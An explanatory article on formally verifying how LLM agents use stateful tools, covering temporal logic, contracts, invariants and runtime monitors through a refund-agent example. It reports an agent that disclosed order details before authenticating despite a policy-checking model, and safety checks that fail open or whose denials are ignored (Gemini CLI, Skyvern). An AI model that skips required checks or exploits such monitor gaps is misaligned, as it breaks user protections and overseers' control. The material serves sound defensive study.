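# Verifying how AI agents use stateful tools: contracts, temporal logic and model checking

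## What does it mean to check an agent's behaviour over time?

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to decide whether a system obeys stated rules. Engineers developed it for hardware and for programs that run at the same time. In the last few years, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task by repeatedly calling software tools and reading the results. Many of those tools make lasting changes. A call may delete a file, close a support ticket or send money, and it may be impossible to undo. The order, number or timing of these calls can be wrong even when each call looks fine on its own.

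*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a test suite for customer-service agents. A customer, Sofia Li, asked to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The shop's policy required the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. Instead, the agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details, even though a second language model was there to check its output against the policy. The lookup itself worked as designed but came too early.

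### The agent loop, state and trace

Kamath and colleagues divide an agent into a language model, a tool runner, and a runtime that connects the two. In each round, the runtime gives the model the text of the task so far, and the model produces more text. If the new text contains a tool call (a tool's name with its arguments), the runtime extracts the call and passes it to the tool runner, which executes it. The runtime then adds the result to the text that the model reads in the next round. This repeats until the model finishes the task.

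The tool runner also keeps data between calls. Kamath and colleagues write the runner as a function that takes the current data, a tool and its arguments, and returns an output and new data. A tool is stateful if its effect or result depends on this lasting data, or if it changes that data. A tool that adds two numbers is not stateful, but one that reads an order is, even though it changes nothing, because its answer depends on what the database holds at that moment.

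Lamport's *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (2019) defines a state as an assignment of values to variables, and a step as a pair of consecutive states. For an agent, a useful state describes everything relevant to the rules at one moment, such as who has logged in, which approvals exist, how much money has gone out, and what time it is. A trace is the sequence of states and tool calls in one run.

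Systems differ in how much of this they record. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) logs each tool call with its arguments and result, and *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also logs the call's position in the run. Kamath and colleagues add information about the tools' stored data, because a rule may depend on a fact that never appeared in any call or result, such as an order's original payment method.

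### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent with four tools: `authenticate` confirms a customer's identity, `read_order` fetches an order, `ask_approval` asks a supervisor to approve a proposed refund, and `pay_refund` sends the money. The shop has four rules.

1. The agent authenticates the customer before it reads an order.
2. The agent pays at most one refund per order.
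3. The agent eventually pays every approved refund or hands the case to a person.
4. The agent pays a refund only within 24 hours of its approval.

Here is a trace that obeys all of them.

| Step | Tool call | Result | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `authenticate` (email address) | customer C7 | C7 has logged in |
| 2 | `read_order` (order 12) | €80, belongs to C7 | no change |
| 3 | `ask_approval` (order 12, €80) | approved | approval for order 12, Monday 10:00 |
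| 4 | `pay_refund` (order 12, €80) | confirmation number | one refund paid on order 12, Monday 10:05 |

A precondition is a statement that must hold before a tool call. For a payment tool, He and colleagues give the example that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid. A postcondition must hold after the call, for instance that the tool has returned a confirmation number. Together they form the tool's contract, which applies to each call separately, regardless of the rest of the trace.

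### Safety and liveness

Rules about sequences come in two basic kinds. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned these slogans into definitions. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property P as the set of executions that obey the rule. Write σᵢ for the first i states of an execution σ. Then P is a safety property if

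σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

In words, every execution that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no future can repair. P is a liveness property if

for every finite sequence α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

Here the situation is never hopeless. However badly things have gone so far, some future still satisfies the rule.

Lamport's test for a safety property is that if a run violates it, one can point to the place where the violation happens. Swapping the first two steps of the refund trace would violate rule 1 at the early `read_order`, and repeating the last step would violate rule 2 at the second payment. Rule 2 would stay violated even if the customer sent the extra money back, because the trace would still contain two payments.

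Rule 4 is also a safety property, even though it mentions time. It forbids paying more than 24 hours after approval, but it does not require the agent to pay. If the agent pays on Wednesday for a Monday approval, that payment is the step that breaks the rule.

Rule 3 is the liveness property. Cut the trace after step 3 and nothing has gone wrong yet, since the payment may still come. The same holds an hour later, and a month later. (After 24 hours rule 4 closes off the payment, unless the supervisor approves again, but the agent can still hand the case to a person.)

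Contracts also fit the division into safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider classify as a safety property the requirement that a program started in a state satisfying its precondition never ends in a state violating its postcondition. A separate liveness property requires the program to end.

An agent that never calls any tool satisfies all four rules, because rules 1, 2 and 4 only forbid things and rule 3 applies only once an approval exists. He and colleagues therefore count an execution as successful only if it obeys the specifications and produces the outcome the user's task called for.

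### The temporal operators

Temporal logic is a language for statements about sequences of states. A formula is true or false at each position in a trace, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first position. In the formulas below, *read* and *pay* are true where the agent makes those calls, *auth* is true where authentication succeeds, and *approved* is true where approval succeeds. The formulas all concern one customer and one order.

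**Always (G, for "globally").** Gφ is true if φ holds now and at every later position. With a variable *logged_in* that stays true after authentication, rule 1 becomes

G(¬logged_in → ¬read).

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a formula of the same form to forbid data access in any state without authentication.

**Eventually (F, for "future").** Fφ is true if φ holds now or at some later position. Rule 3 is

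G(approved → F(pay ∨ handed_over)).

The outer G makes the rule apply to every approval. This common pattern is called "leads to" and has its own symbol in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems change state.

**Next (X).** Xφ is true if φ holds at the next position. It earns its place in rule 2:

G(pay → ¬X F pay).

The X starts the search for a second payment at the step after the first. Without it, even a single payment would violate the formula, because "eventually" includes the present moment.

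**Until (U).** φ U ψ is true if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position before that. The formula ¬read U auth is stricter than rule 1, because it requires authentication to happen eventually as well as forbidding reads before it. If a customer gives up before logging in and the agent reads nothing, the agent has broken no rule, but the formula is false because *auth* never occurred. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness but combines the two: φ must hold until ψ does (safety), and ψ must eventually hold (liveness). They proved that every property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

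**Once in the past (O).** Oφ is true if φ holds now or held at some earlier position. This gives the most natural form of rule 1,

G(read → O auth),

and the customer who gives up no longer causes trouble. Past operators are a convenience more than an extension. De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, note that a logic with only past operators can express exactly what the version with future operators can on finite traces, although translating from one to the other is expensive.

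Rule 4 needs a clock. Some temporal logics attach a time window to the operator, so that O[0,24] means "at some point in the last 24 hours", and the rule becomes

G(pay → O[0,24] approved).

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests nearly the same rule, with data exports in place of payments and a user's consent in place of approval. The monitoring program MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and reported a violation for one made 48 hours after. It also accepted an export made 10 hours after the user renewed consent. The test shows that elapsed time alone can change the verdict on an otherwise identical action, but it does not measure accuracy in real use because the traces were written by hand.

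With several customers and orders, the formulas must also match identities, to detect an agent that authenticates one customer and then reads another's order. The rule that Kamath and colleagues wrote for the Sofia Li case requires that the earlier authentication succeeded, that the order exists, and that the authenticated customer owns it.

### Finite traces and branching futures

The original theory concerns infinite sequences, but a conversation about a refund ends. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, examines what changes when traces are finite. On an infinite trace, the formula G F *queue_empty* means that the queue of open refunds is empty infinitely often, but on a finite trace it means only that the queue is empty at the last position. The "next" operator changes too, since Xφ is false at the last position whatever φ is.

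On a finite trace, Rule 3 means that every approval is followed by its payment or handover before the trace ends. A trace can therefore violate the rule only once the run has finished, because until then a missing payment or handover could still happen. Anyone checking a trace against an "eventually" rule first needs to know whether the run has ended.

The formulas so far each describe a single line of events. At most moments, however, an agent could do several different things, and its possible futures form a tree. Branching-time logic adds two symbols for this: A for "on all paths" and E for "on some path". Consider two requirements on an approved refund:

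AG(approved → AF(pay ∨ handed_over))

AG(approved → EF(pay ∨ handed_over))

The first formula applies rule 3 to every possible run. The second is weaker and requires only that, from any approval, there is some way to reach a payment or a handover. An agent that could keep rereading the order forever fails the first formula but may well pass the second. The second is still useful for finding dead ends, such as an approved refund on an order that the shop has since locked, when the agent has no tool for reaching a person. Linear formulas cannot express this weaker requirement because, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, they describe the runs that actually happen and so cannot state that an action is possible.

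### Three kinds of check

People use the word "verified" for at least three different activities, and a positive result means something different in each.

**Model checking** uses a program to check whether every possible run of a model satisfies a rule. A model here is a simplified mathematical description of the states a system can be in and the steps it can take. If a run breaks the rule, the program returns it as a counterexample. For rule 2 this would be a short run that ends in a second payment, and for rule 3 a run that loops forever without sending the refund. The check does not require predicting what a language model will choose, which nobody can do. Dantas and colleagues describe models that treat the language model as a source of arbitrary choices, so the check covers every permitted call it could make next.

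A positive verdict means that no run of the *model* breaks the rule, but it doesn't show that the real agent and its tools behave like the model. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) name this as a main weakness of TLA+, because if the code changes and the model does not, the guarantee may no longer hold for the code.

**Plan checking** examines a single plan before the agent carries it out. The agent writes down which tools it will call, in what order and under what conditions, and a program checks the plan against the rules. In an example from He and colleagues, a plan for cancelling a flight reservation looks up the booking, computes its age and cancels if the booking is less than a day old, but it omits a required check that the passenger has not already flown. Their verifier rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool. Plan checking can also use model checking.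 *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a system that turns each plan into a small finite model and gives that to a model checker.

A plan can branch, so a positive verdict covers many possible runs. It applies only if the agent follows the plan and the tools behave as their contracts specify. The agent may depart from the plan, so He et al. check every call again during execution, even when the whole plan has passed.

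**Monitoring** covers one run. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the trace against a rule while the agent acts, and it may block a call that would break the rule. It needs no model of the agent, so it works even when the agent's inner workings are unknown. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, argue that a monitor should have three verdicts: "true" if every continuation of the trace will satisfy the rule, "false" if none can, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

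For the refund agent, rule 1 becomes true for the rest of the conversation once the customer logs in, provided no order was read before then. Rule 2 stays inconclusive until a second payment makes it false, because the next call could always be that payment. So in practice a "pass" from a monitor usually means "no violation so far", and it doesn't show whether other runs comply. Rule 3 stays inconclusive for as long as the agent keeps running and new approvals can arrive. Elkoussy and Perez have the same difficulty with rules of this kind, so they evaluate them on the completed trace instead of before each call.

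## What can a contract on a single tool call guarantee?

The smallest thing to check about an agent is a single tool call. For a call t with precondition P and postcondition Q, the contract has a standard notation, the Hoare triple:

{P} t {Q}

The triple is true if Q holds after every call that starts with P true and returns. It guarantees nothing about a call that starts with P false or never returns.

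Tony Hoare introduced triples in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), with rules for proving them about ordinary programs. Bertrand Meyer built a software design method on them, design by contract, which he described in a 1992 article. Under this method, the caller must make the precondition true, and the routine it calls must then make the postcondition true. If the precondition fails, the bug is in the caller, and if the precondition holds but the postcondition fails, the bug is in the routine. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) names JML for Java and Spec# for C# as languages that put the method into practice. For an agent, the caller is a language model and the routine is usually ordinary code, so the two halves of the contract need different treatment.

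### Chaining two calls

Write s; t for call s followed by call t. Hoare's rules allow this step:

if {P} s {Q} and {Q′} t {R} are true, and Q implies Q′, then {P} s; t {R} is true.

Take `authenticate` followed by `read_order` for order 12. A sensible precondition for reading the order is that its owner has logged in, or *logged_in* = *owner*(12). Leaving failed logins aside for a moment, `authenticate` guarantees that *logged_in* = C7. That isn't enough, because "C7 has logged in" doesn't imply "the owner of order 12 has logged in". The missing fact is that C7 owns the order. Since `authenticate` doesn't change who owns what, this fact survives the call if it was true before:

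{*owner*(12) = C7} `authenticate` {*logged_in* = C7 and *owner*(12) = C7}

{*logged_in* = *owner*(12)} `read_order` {the result is the record of order 12}

Now the first postcondition implies the second precondition, so the two triples combine into one. If order 12 belongs to C7, authenticating C7 and then reading the order returns order 12's record to C7.

But logins can fail, so a truthful postcondition for `authenticate` is "either C7 has logged in, or the login failed and nobody has". This no longer implies the precondition for reading the order. The chain holds only if the agent checks the result and continues only after a success, and nobody can prove that a language model will do that. So a program has to test the precondition when the agent attempts the call. Such a test would have stopped the early lookup in the Sofia Li case, provided the system stored who had logged in.

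### Invariants

An invariant is a statement I that is true at the start and stays true through every call. To establish it, one shows for each tool t that

{I and P} t {I},

where P is that tool's precondition. By induction, I then holds after any number of calls in any order.

For example, let I be "the total refunded on an order never exceeds its price". If `pay_refund` has the precondition that the amount already refunded plus the new amount is at most the price, then a payment preserves I. The other three tools preserve I because they change neither the refunded total nor the price. These four short proofs rule out over-refunding in traces of every length, whatever the language model does, which is the most that contracts on single calls can achieve.

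The proofs must cover everything that can change the data, including programs and people outside the agent. If an employee cuts the price of order 12 to €60 after the agent has refunded €80, the invariant no longer holds, even though the agent has done nothing more. This invariant is also weaker than rule 2, since two refunds of €40 would satisfy it.

### Proving a contract and asserting it

Proving {P} t {Q} means showing from the tool's code that whenever P holds before a call, Q holds after it. A proof covers all calls, but it needs the code or a description one is willing to trust. Asserting {P} t {Q} means testing P just before a particular call and Q just after. This doesn't need the code, so it also works on a closed service such as a payment company's, but it covers only the calls that happen.

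The program can refuse the call if an asserted precondition fails, but by the time an asserted postcondition fails, the tool has already acted. This hardly matters for a weather lookup but may matter a great deal for a payment.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, built a system of such assertions for language models. It keeps a typed symbolic state, a list of entries that each hold a key, a value and a type, such as (*logged_in*, C7, customer number). The list is meant to contain only information that the system has verified. When the model asks for a tool, ToolGate does the following:

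1. It searches the tool library for up to ten candidates and ranks them by relevance.
2. It skips any candidate whose precondition is false in the current symbolic state.
3. It generates the arguments for a remaining candidate and runs the tool.
4. It tests the result against the postcondition. If the result passes, ToolGate adds it to the symbolic state. Otherwise it discards the result, leaves the state unchanged and tries the next candidate.

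The paper's rule for a single step concerns a state S, a result r and an updated state S′. Suppose that P holds in S, that running t produces r, that Q holds of S and r, and that the update preserves the invariant. Then

{P and I} t {Q and I},

where the second I refers to S′. Induction over the steps extends the invariant to the whole run.

Liu and colleagues define a step as safe if, whenever ToolGate accepts a result, the postcondition holds and the state changes accordingly. But ToolGate accepts a result only when the postcondition holds, so every step is safe by definition. Their theorem guarantees that the symbolic state contains only results that passed their tests, but it doesn't cover what the tool did to the outside world.

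In one of the paper's examples, a weather tool returns the temperature and conditions in New York but omits the humidity, which its contract requires. ToolGate rejects the result and gets a complete one from a second weather service. Suppose the refund shop also has two tools, one that refunds to a card and one that refunds by bank transfer. The card tool sends €80, but its reply lacks a confirmation number. ToolGate would discard the reply, keep a symbolic state in which no refund exists, and try the bank transfer. The customer would receive €160, but the symbolic state would record only one payment. If a payment's postcondition failed, a safer system would check whether the money had been sent before trying anything else.

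A second limitation is that the published algorithm tests the precondition before it generates the arguments. A precondition can therefore require that someone has logged in, but it can require that this person owns the order the agent is about to read only if the order number is already in the state.

The checks seem to help agents complete tasks. On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real online services, GPT-5.2 with ToolGate completed 57.0% on average, against 51.5% for the best competing method. The benchmark has only 33 tasks on managing code repositories and 40 on financial analysis, so the lead in each of those groups is two tasks. Removing only the preconditions lowered the average to 52.5%, removing only the postconditions lowered it to 46.2%, and removing all contract checks lowered it to 37.6%.

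The checks rejected 29.4% of attempted calls. The most common reasons were invented values, such as file identifiers that don't exist (8.4% of calls), and empty results (6.3%). Only 4.1% of calls failed because an earlier step was missing, so most of the benefit came from catching bad data. The benchmark scores measure completed tasks, not whether the agent followed rules like the refund shop's.

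### Learning contracts from documentation and traces

Someone has to write a contract for each tool, and an agent may have hundreds. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to infer the contracts. Each contract lists the facts a tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk level and optionally a cost. The format is derived from STRIPS, a 1971 planning system that described actions by their conditions and effects. A filter uses the contracts to show the agent only the tool it needs next.

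The test library had 100 synthetic tools, including many deliberate distractors, and 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. The researchers compared the inferred contracts with correct ones they had written. They also checked, at each of the 283 steps in the tasks' correct solutions, whether the filter would have shown the right next tool.

With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation, the filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps. The figure was the same for contracts inferred from schemas (formal descriptions of a tool's inputs and outputs). In 7.8% of steps the filter showed no tool, which would leave an agent stuck. With contracts inferred from execution traces, it showed the right tool in every step.

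The documentation was least helpful for inferring a tool's effects. For instance, several models correctly inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one particular event. A trace includes that identifier because it records the state before and after the call. In full runs with four models, the task success rate was 98.0% with contracts inferred from documentation and traces together, 99.0% with hand-written contracts, and 77.5% when the agent was shown all 100 tools.

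The perfect score for traces is weak evidence of how well they would work in practice, because the traces came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks and the test followed correct solutions too. The models had therefore been given the same state changes they were tested on. Real logs would be noisier and would miss rare cases.

Preconditions are also hard to infer from successful traces. If every recorded refund followed an approval, the traces don't show whether the payment tool *requires* approval or staff just always asked for it. Failed calls would help distinguish the two, but the experiments mostly used successful ones. Because the contracts list only facts that a call makes true, they also can't express that a payment uses up its approval. This limitation would cause problems for the refund shop's rules, though it may be harmless for filtering.

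### Contracts for a whole session

Bhardwaj extends contracts from single calls to whole sessions. An Agent Behavioral Contract contains preconditions on the initial state, invariants on every state, and "governance" constraints on every action, such as spending limits or forbidden tools. Invariants and governance constraints can be hard or soft. One violation of a hard constraint breaks the contract. The agent may violate a soft constraint, such as keeping a professional tone, as long as it recovers within a set number of steps. The contract can include corrective actions to help it recover.

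Since language models are unpredictable, the definition of compliance uses probabilities. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract if, given the preconditions, each of these statements is true with probability at least p:

- All hard constraints hold at every step of the session.
- Whenever the share of soft constraints that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least that level within k steps.

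Recovery can make a large difference to these numbers. Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. The chance of 100 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, then the chance that none goes unrepaired is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95.

That is reasonable for tone, which the agent can correct in its next message. It doesn't help with rule 2, because violations of that rule are permanent. The relevant figure for such a rule is still 37%.

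Session contracts can also be chained when one agent hands its work to another. As with tool calls, the first agent's postcondition, together with whatever the handover guarantees, must imply the second agent's precondition. Bhardwaj adds that the agents' rules on permitted actions must not conflict, and that recovery by the first agent must not invalidate the second agent's starting conditions. A chain of proved triples is itself proved, but when contracts hold only with some probability, those probabilities multiply. If five agents each comply with probability 0.95, and the four handovers between them each succeed with probability 0.98, the lower bound for the whole chain is only about 71%, and even that assumes the failures are suitably independent.

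The main theorem concerns "drift", a score for how far an agent's behaviour has moved away from its contract. The model of drift is

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW,

where D is the drift, α is the rate at which the agent tends to go astray, γ is the strength of recovery and σ dW is random noise. In the long run, average drift settles at α/γ, so stronger recovery means less drift. The mathematics is standard. What needs testing is whether real agents follow the equation, and the paper's own experiments give reasons for doubt.

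In sessions of 12 turns, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for the first eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the last, although the equation predicts that it would level off. A more serious discrepancy appeared in a separate experiment with recovery switched off. The equation predicts that this would increase drift, but average drift for each of the four models tested was identical with and without recovery, to three decimal places. Bhardwaj takes this as evidence that drift measurement works independently of enforcement, but it is also evidence against the claim that enforcement keeps drift down.

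The results for hard constraints are also modest. Seven models playing a financial adviser satisfied an average of 97.3% of hard constraints with a contract and 96.1% without one. The difference was statistically significant for only two models. The monitor logged hard violations but did not block them. The agents with contracts had also received the rules in their instructions, so the small gain may come from having read them.

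The paper's main finding is that contracts exposed about six soft violations per session that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But the same evaluator found only 0.1 per session in the sessions without contracts. If it applied the same tests to both, the agents with contracts behaved worse on soft constraints. Either way, a session contract of this kind mainly measures how agents behave. For an action like a payment, the shop would still need a precondition that blocks the call.

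### How complete are the checks in real agents?

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines contracts on calls to the language model, rather than calls to tools, in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. It covers 496 places in the code where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. In the triple {P} t {Q}, t is here the model call. No one can prove Q from the model's code, so Q is guaranteed only where the surrounding program checks it.

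Missing checks are harder to find than existing ones because they leave no trace in the code. The researchers therefore had one AI agent describe the purpose of each call without mentioning how the code worked. A second agent, which never saw the code, used the description to derive the constraints the call needed. A third extracted the constraints the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked either all the results or a sample.

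Of 2,699 expected constraints, 63% were not fully met. Most of these were partly met, for example on the program's main path but not on an alternative one. Although 82% of call sites had checks both before and after the model call, only 5.3% satisfied their whole expected contract. The typical site satisfied a third of its contract. Programs tended to check the form of a reply, such as whether it could be parsed, but not its meaning, such as whether the model had chosen a permitted tool.

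Some checks can fail to stop a forbidden call. Gemini CLI has an optional safety feature that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. If the request fails or the reply is empty or unreadable, the program allows the call. In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy check denied a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision.

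The 63% figure overstates the danger. Deciding which constraints to expect involves judgement, and the researchers' own screening set aside 83% of the gaps, often because the gap could not affect what the program did with the reply or another check stopped the bad value. They traced the remaining serious gaps to 60 distinct faults and triggered 38 of them. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped the original exploit for all 38, but completely closed only 23 faults. Contracts on single calls are therefore worth having, and the usual problem is that programs enforce only part of them.

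### Obligations that outlast a call

A tool can also return something that restricts what the agent may do later. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) call this kind of output an observation contract in *CONTRACTBENCH*. A typical example is a temporary download link from a cloud storage service. The link works only until it expires, and the agent must pass it on exactly as received because it contains a signature.

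Formally, an observation contract consists of an item o, the time it was issued, a lifetime τ and an integrity test π. If the agent later submits an item o′ at time t′, the submission satisfies the contract when

issue time ≤ t′ < issue time + τ, and π(o′) = 1.

The two conditions can fail separately. Fetching a fresh link fixes an expired one, but it doesn't help an agent that garbles every link it copies.

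The benchmark has 33 tasks built on such items, including login tokens, signed requests and limits on how often a service may be called. A simulated clock controls the time, and a program scores each run from the log of requests, so the agent's own account of its work doesn't affect the result. In results from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did best of 38 models, succeeding in 77 of 99 runs (77.8%). Newer models didn't always do better. Successive versions of GPT-5 scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%. More capable models have come out since, so these scores don't show the limit of current models.

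In many of these failures, the service's contract works as intended. It rejects the expired link, and the agent fails to finish the task. A precondition protects the data behind a tool, but it doesn't ensure that the agent plans its calls in time.

The refund agent's approval has the same structure as the download link. The item is an approval of €80 for order 12, issued on Monday at 10:00 and valid for 24 hours. The integrity test checks that the order and the amount have not changed. `ask_approval` fulfils its contract when it issues the approval, but that call cannot prevent a payment on Wednesday. The precondition of `pay_refund` can block the late payment, but only if the system still has the time and amount of the approval.

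## Which requirements lie beyond pre- and postconditions?

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of a policy that requires approval before a refund. Whether a refund complies depends on earlier calls as well as on the refund itself, so whether a contract on a single call can express the policy depends on which data its precondition can read.

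### Two histories that end in the same state

Suppose the shop's database holds customers, orders, approvals and payments, but nothing about logins. Customer C7 owns order 12. Compare two histories:

- **A:** the agent has authenticated C7.
- **B:** the agent has not called any tool.

Authentication changes nothing in this database, so histories A and B end in the same state s. Rule 1 permits `read_order` (order 12) after A and forbids it after B. A precondition depends only on the current state and the proposed call, which are the same after both histories, so it must either allow the call in both cases or block it in both. If it allows the call, the agent can read the order without authentication after B, and if it blocks the call, the agent cannot make the read that rule 1 permits after A. Therefore, no precondition on this database can express rule 1.

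The argument generalises. Write state(h) for the state after history h. A precondition can express a rule about the next call exactly when, for all histories h₁ and h₂,

state(h₁) = state(h₂) ⇒ the rule permits the same calls after h₁ as after h₂.

The example shows why the condition is necessary. The condition is also sufficient. Let P(s, c) be true when the rule permits call c after the histories that end in s. The condition guarantees that the rule permits c after all of those histories or none of them, so P is well defined.

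One solution is to put evidence of the earlier call in the arguments. Suppose `authenticate` returns a signed token that only the shop's login service can produce, and `read_order` requires this token as an argument. Then the calls after A and B differ, because after B the agent has no valid token. An unsigned argument such as "already authenticated: yes" wouldn't help, because the language model could write it without authenticating. A signed approval wouldn't enforce rule 2, because the agent could present it twice, and the two calls would look identical unless the shop recorded the first payment.

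### Adding history to the state

The usual fix is a history variable, which records past events without changing what the system does. Susan Owicki and David Gries used such variables, which they called "auxiliary variables", in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs* (1976). A program may update an auxiliary variable, but the variable may not influence any branch or ordinary variable, so deleting it after the proof does not affect the program. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1991), gave general conditions under which adding a history variable leaves a system's visible behaviour unchanged.

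For rule 1, the variable is *logged_in*. It has different values after A and B, so the precondition *logged_in* = *owner*(12) distinguishes them. A history variable used only in a proof doesn't have to exist in the running system. But the runtime has to read this one to block calls, so the shop must store it.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses the same solution. In its system, PC2, a tool call runs only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the call keeps the contract's clauses true. Each clause is a condition on a single state, but a footnote to the definition of a state allows whoever writes the contract to include the relevant history, so clauses can express rules about a whole session. In the main example, an agent arranges a family's trip, and the state includes the total spent so far and the list of everyone who has received the passport.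 The budget limit and the rule about disclosing the passport are then conditions on one state, although both concern every call the agent has made. ToolGate's symbolic state also carries history, because it accumulates the results that passed their tests.

### An automaton for "at most one refund"

One can often store the state of a small automaton instead of the events themselves. The automaton reads the trace one call at a time and keeps only what the rule needs. For rule 2 and a single order, three states are enough:

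| Current state | After a payment on this order | After any other call |
|---|---|---|
| unpaid | paid | unpaid |
| paid | violated | paid |
| violated | violated | violated |

Let q(o) be the automaton's state for order o, with the initial value "unpaid". The contract for the payment tool is

{q(o) = unpaid} `pay_refund` (order o) {q(o) = paid}.

All other tools leave q(o) unchanged. The proof of rule 2 uses the invariant that either q(o) = unpaid and the trace contains no payment on o, or q(o) = paid and the trace contains exactly one. The invariant is true at the start. A payment on o can happen only when q(o) = unpaid, so it takes the trace from no payments on o to one. Other calls change neither q(o) nor the number of payments on o. By induction, the automaton never reaches "violated".

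This contract also blocks the second of two €40 refunds on an €80 order, even though the invariant on the refunded total would allow it. q(o) has to change when the payment goes out. If it changed only when the confirmation arrived, a lost reply would leave a paid order marked as unpaid.

The amount of history that must be stored depends on the rule. Two histories can share a stored state if the rule permits exactly the same continuations after both (the Myhill–Nerode equivalence in automata theory). Rule 2 requires one bit per order, recording whether an earlier payment exists. Rule 4 requires only the time of the latest approval. For 50 orders, rule 2 requires 50 bits, which have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations. That number may be a serious problem for a program that explores every reachable state, though not for one that just looks up one bit before a payment.

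### Which rules become preconditions?

The repair works for every safety property. We store the whole history h and give each call c the precondition that h followed by c has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

If a run breaks the property, then by Alpern and Schneider's definition some finite beginning of the run has no continuation that satisfies the property. The last call in that beginning therefore fails this test. Conversely, a run that satisfies the property passes the test at every call, because the rest of the run is the required continuation. The precondition therefore blocks exactly the runs that break the property.

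In *Another Glance at the Alpern-Schneider Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, Gumm gives a related result for systems described in the style of UNITY, a formalism for concurrent programs. In these systems, a set of forbidden pairs of successive states characterises a safety property. A contract is similar because it also rules out certain pairs of states before and after a call.

The general proof leaves some practical difficulties. The test may not be computable. "The agent never starts a script that would run forever" is a safety property, but no program can decide for every script whether it would run forever. As with invariants, people can also break the rule themselves, for example by paying a second refund by hand.

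The last difficulty is that the violation may lie in a call's effect, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose a rule forbids showing the agent another customer's address, and `read_order` sometimes returns one by mistake. The precondition must then reject every call that *could* return such an address. Ciliberto and colleagues make this idea precise with a model of each tool. Let D(i, s, s′) be true if state s′ can occur during a call with input i that starts in state s, and let C be the contract's clauses. The agent must prove that

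C(s′) is true for every s′ with D(i, s, s′),

and that at least one such s′ exists. Without the second requirement, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be no s′ to check. The agent may also see only part of s, in which case the proof must cover every state that fits what it can see.

### Splitting a rule into safety and liveness

Many requirements combine something forbidden with something required. Consider P, "the agent pays exactly one refund on order 12". Alpern and Schneider's proof that every property splits into a safety part and a liveness part shows how to take it apart:

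- The safety part S contains every trace whose finite beginnings can all still be extended to satisfy P. Here this means at most one payment.
- The liveness part L contains every trace that satisfies P, together with every trace outside S. Here this means exactly one payment or more than one, which is to say at least one.

A trace in both S and L satisfies P, because every trace in L that violates P is outside S. L is also a liveness property, because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some continuation satisfies P, it is in L. If none does, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

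A precondition can enforce "at most one" but not "at least one". Proofs of the two kinds of requirement also differ. Alpern and Schneider note that safety proofs use an invariant, as in the proof of rule 2, while liveness proofs use a quantity that cannot decrease forever.

If several safety properties must all hold, their combination is also a safety property, so the runtime can enforce rules 1, 2 and 4 by running their automata side by side. Two liveness properties need not combine into another liveness property, because they can contradict each other. For example, any finite beginning can be extended to satisfy either "the order is eventually locked for good" or "the order is eventually unlocked for good", but no trace satisfies both.

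### Making sure that the agent acts

A stronger kind of contract guarantees that a call returns and that its postcondition then holds. With such a contract, `pay_refund` always finishes once the agent calls it. But after a refund is approved, the agent might keep reading order 12 forever and never call `pay_refund`. Every read would satisfy its contract, and the customer would never get the money. Storing more history doesn't solve this, because a precondition can block a call but can't force the agent to make one.

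For an ordinary program, one would prove progress with a ranking function, which assigns each state a natural number that decreases at every step until the program reaches the goal. Since a natural number can't decrease forever, the program must reach the goal. If a loop pays one outstanding refund on each pass and no new ones arrive, the number of outstanding refunds is a ranking function.

An agent that can choose freely has no such function, because reading an order leaves the number of outstanding refunds unchanged. The shop can create one by limiting the agent's choices. Suppose the runtime starts a counter at five when a supervisor approves a refund. It lowers the counter after every call other than a payment or handover, and after every minute in which the agent makes no call. If the counter reaches zero, the runtime hands the case to a person. The counter is a ranking function, and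 rule 3 holds whatever the language model does, provided the handover works. The shop has in effect replaced "eventually" with a deadline, which is a safety property.

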